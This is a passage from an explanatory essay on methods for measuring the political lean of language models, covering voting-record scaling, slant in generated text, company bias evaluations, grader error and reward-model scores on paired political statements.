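An actor's estimated position can also depend on the number of dimensions in the model. Vafa and colleagues found that Senator Bernie Sanders looked fairly moderate in a one-dimensional model of votes in a single Congress, but was the third most extreme Democrat in a version of NOMINATE with two dimensions and votes from several Congresses. Aldahoul and colleagues also report a second dimension, usually associated with civil rights, and describe the models as more liberal than most Democrats on it. But they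 describe the positive end of this dimension as conservative and place most of the models above the Republicans, so it's unclear whether the models are liberal or conservative on this dimension.

### What an average can hide

The central argument of the study is that a moderate average can conceal strongly partisan positions that cancel out. To show this, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model separately on eight topics from the 2022 survey. On each topic, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. These are the scores of the median voter and eight of the models, with a simple average of the eight topics in the last row:

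| Topic | Median voter | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Phi 3.5 MoE | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Guns | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
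| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.65 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.45 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.84 | −0.52 |
| Spending | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.07 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
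| Average | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.22 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE have almost the same average, close to the median voter, but they would give very different answers about policing. Haiku is between the two groups of partisans on every topic, whereas Phi is more conservative than strong Republicans on guns and policing and more liberal than strong Democrats on climate and health care. The standard deviation of the eight scores is 0.27 for Haiku and 0.68 for Phi.

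For most models, though, the positions don't cancel out evenly. Across all models and topics, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. A typical model is liberal on health care, spending and climate, and closer to the middle on guns and immigration. A model can end up to the left of the average strong Democrat just by giving the standard liberal answer to every question, because strong Democrats sometimes give conservative answers.

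The topic scores are based on few questions, from four on immigration to eight on policing. Many models have identical immigration scores, such as 0.00 or 0.50, so a single answer may move a model's score by half the distance between strong partisans. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70 on abortion with the 2022 questions and −0.21 with the 2024 questions. Haiku's scores were also much more spread out in 2024. The evidence that models mix liberal and conservative positions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular model's position on a topic.

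Aldahoul and colleagues also measured inconsistency directly. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The models averaged 0.60, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. They therefore conclude that models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

When every answer is +1 or −1, this variance is 1 − *m*², where *m* is the average answer, so it adds no information beyond the average. Anyone with an average near zero must have a high variance. The measure can't distinguish a person with moderate views from one with a mixture of extreme views, because a yes-or-no question has no moderate answer. A variance of 0.60 for a left-leaning model means that about 18 percent of its answers were conservative.

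On the same questions, the post-trained versions of all three models scored to the left of their base versions on the 2022 scale, by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. The share of conservative answers fell from 46 to 20 percent in Qwen and from 26 to 17 percent in Llama. The answers of Qwen's base model split almost evenly between liberal and conservative, which could come from balanced views or from answers that have little to do with politics. Llama's base model already leaned left, so post-training wasn't the only source of its lean.

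### Motions in three European parliaments

American votes mostly set one party against another. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected motions from the parliaments of three countries with many parties: the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They kept only the clauses proposing action, since the preambles often contain persuasive language. They told each model to vote "for" or "against", and also allowed "abstain" for Spain, but didn't tell it to play a politician.

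| Country | Motions | Parties | Highest agreement with models | Lowest agreement with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

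The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and some small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The pattern was similar in all three countries, and also for one model built for Norwegian and one built for Spanish.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the economic and cultural scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which run from 0 to 10. They fitted a regression to predict parties' expert ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. To check the regression, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. These predictions accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the variation in ratings between parties.

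In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one. Progressive Dutch parties score around 1 or 2 on the cultural scale, so the models were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties on that scale, even though their votes agreed most with the left. This may be because a regression tends to place an erratic voter near the average party. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions.

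The same study tested whether a model's vote depends on who proposes a motion. Chen and colleagues attributed each motion to every party in turn and measured the change in the share of "for" votes. If a model supports 60 percent of motions with no party named and 50 percent when the prompt attributes them to Vox, the change is −10 percentage points. Naming right-wing parties lowered support in most models, most clearly in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 7B supported more motions when almost any party was named. Since the motions were otherwise identical, these changes came from what the models had learned about the parties.

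### Separating refusal from lean

Models often decline to vote, which leaves blank cells in the table of votes. Aldahoul and colleagues left eight of 40 models out of their Supreme Court chart because those models answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tested how models respond to information about the user, found that most open models refused less than 1 percent of questions on the first attempt, while all three closed models refused more often.

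Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured refusal separately from political position. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, let models respond in free text, and used another model to sort the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The first stage of the analysis applies the two-parameter item-response formula to refusals, estimating each model's tendency to decline instead of an ideal point. An item's cut point is the level of this tendency above which a model is more likely to decline than to answer. The second stage drops the refusals and estimates each model's left-right position from the remaining answers. It uses a version of the formula for ordered answers, which lets the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" differ in size from the step from "disagree" to "agree".

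ChatGPT 3.5 declined 92.55 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 55.02 percent. Wachter and colleagues also trained a liberal and a conservative version of each model as reference points. These versions declined between 0.42 percent (liberal ChatGPT) and 12.56 percent (conservative Llama) of the time. In the second stage, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the original models' lean by forcing them to answer.

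The refusal rates support part of this conclusion. We can infer little from a forced answer about what ChatGPT 3.5 would have written if it had been free to decline. But a model's position between two deliberately partisan models is weak evidence of balance, since the midpoint depends on how far each was pushed. The second stage also used only the roughly 7 percent of ChatGPT's responses that took a position, and treated 105 responses from each of six models as if they came from 630 respondents. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and both original models are now old.

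### Knowing the map and having a place on it

Language models know a great deal about politicians. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 the names, parties and states of two US senators at a time and asked which was more conservative. They did this for all 5,151 possible pairs in the Senate of 2019–2020 and converted the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players:

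P(ChatGPT picks senator *i* over senator *j*) = logistic(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*).

The scores, *s*, correlated with DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE that covers many Congresses, at 0.967. Much of this correlation comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart, which is easy when the prompt gives the party. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone.

Wu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT wasn't repeating published NOMINATE scores. It ranked Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative senator, while NOMINATE ranked him 38th. It also put Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposed abortion, to the right of the Republican Susan Collins. Its scores were closer to the judgements of political activists than NOMINATE's were, so it had probably combined senators' votes with their reputations in news and commentary.

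These results don't show ChatGPT's own lean, since a liberal and a conservative political scientist could produce the same ranking of senators. But they complicate the voting studies, because a model that can place senators ideologically can answer "how would you vote?" by predicting what a typical member of Congress would do. Its vote will then reflect what it has learned about Congress rather than its own lean.

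That picture may also be more accurate for some political groups than for others. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament more accurately for left-leaning and centrist groups. If a model represents left-wing voting more accurately, asking it to play an unnamed legislator could shift its answers to the left for that reason alone.

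A model may also remember the votes. Many of the bills and cases were in the news before the models' training ended, and Aldahoul and colleagues report no test for memorised results, such as comparing votes from before and after the end of a model's training data. Memory can't easily explain why the models were placed to the left among the justices, because liberals lost most of the close cases in this period and a model repeating the Court's decisions would have moved to the right. A model can also predict a vote without remembering it. Wu and colleagues' scores for gun control predicted senators' votes on a 2022 gun law that passed after ChatGPT's training data ended.

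To check whether the role produced the results, Aldahoul and colleagues changed the prompt for the survey questions. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every prompt, κ averaged 0.72 without the instruction to pretend to be a voter and 0.62 with an instruction to answer "as an LLM". If a model supports about half of the proposals, a κ of 0.72 means that about 14 percent of its answers changed. The role therefore isn't the main source of the lean on survey questions, at least among these 33 models. The check didn't cover bills or court cases, where a role is more likely to make a model imitate a particular kind of person.

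Aldahoul and colleagues write that a language model has no single hidden ideology to estimate, only a family of response patterns that vary with its instructions, and they call their results "role-conditioned ideological patterns". This fits the reversals of GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE, which would be hard to explain if each model had one fixed position. It also limits the comparison with Congress, because a researcher can quickly rewrite the prompt that produces a model's record, whereas senators build their records over years in the same job, watched by voters and party leaders.

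## Measuring political slant in the text that models write for users

People rarely ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of statements. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from a single week. About 5.75 percent of the American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01 percent asked Claude whom or what to vote for. The political share reached about 10 percent on election day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood, but they asked for help deciding how to vote more often in judicial races and ballot measures.

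A model's quiz answers may not predict what it writes for users. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that models often take one position on a multiple-choice question and another when they write freely about the same issue. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the slant, or political lean, of the text itself. They collect realistic requests, classify the stance of each response, and compare the stances with the positions of voters or parties.

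### Building a test from real requests

Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They used filters and GPT-4 to find 32,100 English messages about political matters, grouped similar ones, and turned the groups into 212 issues, such as capitalism and the Yugoslav Wars. About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each with a placeholder and removed any words that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as "write me a poeem about X".

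Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every version with every template gives almost 2.5 million prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt from eight models. Those models were available in November 2024, so the results are now out of date.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each response into one of six categories: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative, and refusal. Röttger and colleagues say a model has a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version fall into one category. GPT-4o mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69, positive on 67 and negative on 44.

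Many of the negative tendencies are uncontroversial, since the issues include domestic violence and racism. But GPT-4o mini also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and the reduction of carbon emissions, and stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. The wording may explain part of this difference. "The reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal, so an essay on it will naturally discuss how to achieve it, while "the ethics of abortion" refers to a debate.

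When the prompt specified a side, GPT-4o mini took that side on 79 percent of issues in the positive version of the prompt and 93 percent in the negative version. The stronger its default stance on an issue, the harder it was to get a text arguing the other side.

These stances don't yet amount to a political lean, because "positive about the issue" is left-wing for some issues and right-wing for others. For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues found matching yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They gave each group of voters and each model a score:

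score = share in favour − share against

On 17 of the 20 issues, the models' scores were closer to Democrats' scores than to Republicans'. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. Röttger and colleagues describe the models as more extreme than either party's voters on ten issues, including this one. However, a model's score measures variation between texts rather than disagreement between people, as the voters' score does. A model that opposes the death penalty in half of its texts and is neutral in the rest scores −0.5, but voters who must answer yes or no score −0.5 only if three quarters of them oppose it.

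### Swedish issues and Swedish parties

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, which also list each party's position, and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 IssueBench templates in Swedish translation and collected 148,302 texts from six models, again in neutral, positive and negative versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts.

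To compare models with parties, they coded the five stances from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged them, leaving out refusals. For example, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 responses to the neutral version of "Sweden should introduce a third legal gender". Of these, 11 were only in favour, 1 was mostly in favour, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly against, 20 were only against and 3 were refusals. Its position is therefore

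(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20)/74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok's texts were also further right than the others' on migration and crime. They strongly favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models' texts averaged close to zero. OpenAI's model was the most restrained, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

No model wrote mainly against any of the proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The models probably supported whatever proposal the prompt contained, much as some survey respondents tend to agree with any statement. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the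 euro, which invites a favourable text.

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places most of the models towards the middle of Swedish politics.

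The scoring makes this conclusion less informative than it sounds. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, which must lie between 1 and 2 because the parties' codes are −2, −1, +1 and +2. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so a neutral model could produce similar figures. It would appear closest to the party with the mildest answers.

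### Essays on the Political Compass Test

Researchers can also keep a quiz's statements and change only the form of the answer. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement, and the test's usual scoring turned the ratings into coordinates. Most models still fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. GPT-5 mini scored −6.2 on the economic axis and −6.3 on the social one, while GPT-4o was near the economic centre at −0.4.

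Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got coordinates of 0.4 and 2.4, which would make them mildly authoritarian. Two different models are unlikely to have ideologies that match so exactly. The figures are probably the constants in the scoring rule, which remain if nearly all the essays are neutral or refuse the task.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also asked the models to write as eight kinds of people with extreme views, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. They plotted the resulting positions on a chart to show the range of views each model would argue. Of the two Claude models, Claude 2.1 covered 0.3 percent of the chart and Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 51.4 percent. Most models could write as extreme left-libertarians but not as authoritarians or right-libertarians. Newer models tended to be further left by default but also covered more of the chart.

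### Asking readers

A classifier's label doesn't show whether a reader would find a text slanted, so Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked readers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed Americans anonymised answers side by side. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements.

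*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Readers saw the largest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second largest in xAI's. Some slants were small, and the overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

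*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a second round of ratings with models released by late summer 2025. This time readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they didn't find noticeably slanted. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models compared.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted and better written. The instruction had its largest effect on Republicans, who also became slightly more interested in using the models.

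Readers can judge how a text comes across, but they may not know whether it's accurate. Hall acknowledges that a correct answer can seem slanted and a wrong one can sound neutral. Most of the 30 topics are more about values than facts, which limits this problem. But cautious wording could make a model seem less slanted even where the evidence is so clear that the caution is misleading.

### The companies' own tests

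OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal ones through neutral ones to charged conservative ones. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

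GPT-5 thinking, the slower reasoning version, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models score about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score zero. Charged questions caused most of the bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

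The grader penalises left-wing and right-wing opinions alike, so the score doesn't show which way a model leans. A model with a low score seldom expresses opinions and seldom leaves out a side, but its remaining faults could still favour one party.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's traffic as of Claude's American traffic, the estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 575 political responses show signs of bias.

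Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting Republican health policy. It uses 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair for even-handedness, meaning that both requests get equally helpful, detailed and well-supported responses. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. The paper also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

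Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). The conditions weren't quite equal, because Anthropic ran the Claude models with a system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's message) that included directions to be balanced on politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site.

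### The Washington Post test and its word limit

Schaul (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published by the Washington Post in June. Schaul gave six models the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

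The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, Arya in 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, Grok 4.3 in 40 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent. Arya belongs to the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises it as conservative. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

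Thirty words leave little room for a second side. A critic on LessWrong repeated the test with two of the models, got results similar to the Post's, and then removed the restrictions one after another. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
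| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, contested questions only | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions where the answer attributed to one side has little support among that side's voters. One of these asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. In the Post's test, every model except Gemini argued only against conquest, which counted as a left-leaning answer even though many conservatives would agree with it.

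So the 80 percent figure mostly reflects the conditions of the test. But the critic also found a lean that the Post's categories don't capture. On the contested questions without a system prompt, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, usually after presenting both sides. The figure for Claude was 30 percent. The Post's method would count all of a model's answers as balanced if they presented both sides, even if every answer recommended the same party's policy.

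### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

These tests give models different tasks and penalise different things:

| Test | What counts as slant | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | A stance that the user didn't ask for, closer to one party's voters | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | A stance that the user didn't ask for, closer to one party's positions | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
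| Azzopardi and Moshfeghi | Essays that agree with the statements of one side | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Text that readers think favours one side | 10,007 Americans |
| OpenAI | Opinions, one-sided coverage and three other faults | GPT-5 thinking |
| Anthropic | Better help for one side than for the other | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Schaul | Arguments from only one side | A reporter |

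In most of Anthropic's tasks the user chooses the side, so the model's default position has little effect on the score. In the Post's test the user asks an open question and the model decides what to include. A model that argues equally well for higher and lower taxes on request, but recommends higher taxes when asked an open question, would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. This difference may explain why readers in Hall's second round rated Grok as the most left-leaning model, while Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test a few months later.

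The length of the answer may also affect the measured slant. OpenAI's models gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's 30-word test and the most neutral texts in the Swedish study, which allowed about 1,000 tokens. The model versions, languages and questions also differed, so length is only one possible explanation.

Two tests treat the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a user asks for an essay on why capitalism is good and the model adds a paragraph on its risks, Röttger and colleagues regard this as a mild distortion of what the user wanted, while Anthropic records the acknowledgement of opposing views as a sign of balance. Which is right depends on whether a fair model should treat both sides' requests equally or keep every text near the political centre.

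### Graders as a source of error

Most of these tests need a judge to read thousands of texts, and the judge's mistakes become part of the score. Röttger and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 70B against 500 responses that two of them had labelled by hand. It scored 0.77 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with human judges on the direction of 90.3 percent of 248 essays. Bruinsma and colleagues published their results before finishing a planned check by two human coders.

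Random errors mostly blur the differences between models, but a politically biased grader can shift every score in the same direction. If a grader labels a tenth of neutral texts as left-leaning, a neutral model will appear to lean left in a tenth of its texts. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones.

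Graders who pass most pairs will often agree by chance, which makes their agreement look better than it is. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. But the six models passed about 90 percent of the pairs on average, and two graders who each passed 90 percent at random would agree 82 percent of the time. If the human raters passed pairs at a similar rate, their agreement was only about 3 points above chance.

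The graders also applied the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between graders was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response politely called the issue complex but did not do the task, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4's score of 66 percent therefore depends partly on which grader Anthropic chose.

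Human judges aren't a neutral standard either, because the average rating depends on who takes part. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, Republicans and Democrats rated the same answers differently. In the Post's test, a second model's labels matched the reporter's 98 percent of the time. This shows that the labels were easy to apply, but not whether opposing military conquest is a left-wing position.

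Hall objects mainly that OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to grade their tests. A model may not detect a slant that it shares, and Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of the American public. Using a competitor's model as the grader removes the conflict of interest, but that model may still miss a slant that both models share. The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 mirror-image pairs through Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with a grader from outside Anthropic, which rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of even-handedness of about 90 percent.

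## Reward scores as a measure of political lean

The graders in these tests read texts that a model has already written. Reward models score candidate answers earlier, during post-training, and the language model gradually shifts towards the kinds of answer that score well. If a reward model scores left-leaning texts above comparable right-leaning ones, post-training may pass that lean on to the language model. Researchers can check a reward model for such a lean by comparing its scores on matched political texts.

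### How a reward model learns to score

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and ask people, or sometimes another AI model, which answer is better. They usually start from a base model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

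The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu and colleagues also used to turn ChatGPT's comparisons of senators into scores. If r(x, A) is the score for answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that raters would split evenly between them. If response A scores 0.5 higher, the predicted probability that a rater would choose it is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62, or 62 percent. A gap of 2 raises this to 88 percent.

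*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the training rule by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the average of

loss = −log logistic(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected answer, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

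Only the gap between scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ideal points. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because raters compare answers to the same prompt, so training does little to determine how an answer about abortion should score relative to an answer about taxes.

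A reward gap predicts what raters would prefer, and a reward model could predict the choices of left-leaning raters without having any political position of its own. ChatGPT's ranking of senators raised a similar problem, but the difference between predicting political preferences and holding them matters less for reward models. Developers train language models to get high reward scores, so the language model learns to write what the raters would have preferred, whatever their reasons.

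### What a single number leaves out

Reward models avoid several problems with questionnaires. They return a number for any text, so they can't refuse, and nobody has to classify a free-text answer. The same text also gets essentially the same score every time. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives avoiding refusals and invalid answers as a reason for studying opinions through rewards.

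The drawback of a reward score is that it combines everything the raters cared about into one number. If an answer is safe but unhelpful, its score reflects a trade-off between the two qualities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also notes that the standard formula cannot represent a tie and that reward models tend to score longer answers higher.

Some sets of preferences don't fit any scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can represent a set of preferences if and only if the log-odds of each preference, log(p/(1 − p)), sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For example, if 62 percent of raters prefer A to B and 62 percent prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 0.5 each, so the log-odds of A over C must be about 1, or 73 percent. If raters split evenly between A and C, which could happen when they care about different things, the fitted scores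 will misstate at least one of the three comparisons.

A reward model can learn a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A gap between the scores of a left-leaning and a right-leaning text could therefore come from tone or style, so the two texts need to be as alike as possible in everything except their politics.

### TwinViews-13k

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, built the TwinViews-13k dataset for this comparison because existing tests such as the Political Compass Test have too few statements. It has 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs in batches of 50. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents", and the right-leaning one is "Paid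 family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers". The examples in MIT News' *Study* include a statement that the government should heavily subsidise health care and one that private markets are the best way to keep it affordable.

Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statements that lacked a political position or took the wrong side. They also had Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, classify every statement as liberal or conservative. It gave the correct label an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements but only 0.65 for right-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 gave clearer results on a sample of 300 pairs, though a closely related model had written the statements. The worst-fitting statements mostly expressed one side's view in the other side's style. For example, a right-leaning statement on school choice said that parents should be free to choose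 an early education that fits their values.

These audits show that the statements are correctly labeled as left- or right-leaning, but not that the two sides are equally well written. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the statements in each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix doesn't include this instruction. Length is probably not a serious problem, since the left-leaning statements in the nine sample pairs they print average 13.7 words and the right-leaning ones 12.7.

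Tone may matter more. In one pair of statements about public transport, the left-leaning statement says that it should be accessible and affordable because this reduces congestion and makes the air cleaner. The right-leaning statement says that investment should be minimised and people should rely on private vehicles, but gives no reason. A conservative would probably have mentioned the cost to taxpayers. Raters who liked statements with reasons would prefer the left-leaning one even if they had no view on public transport.

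Many pairs cover the same topic in slightly different words. This makes the results less dependent on any one phrasing, but leaves far fewer than 13,855 independent comparisons.

### Three preference-trained reward models

Fulay and colleagues scored the statements with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on preference data. The smallest, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, has about 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The second, from a project called RAFT, has 3 billion, and the third, UltraRM, has 13 billion. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score than the right-leaning ones. The standardised gap was smallest for OpenAssistant's model and largest for UltraRM.

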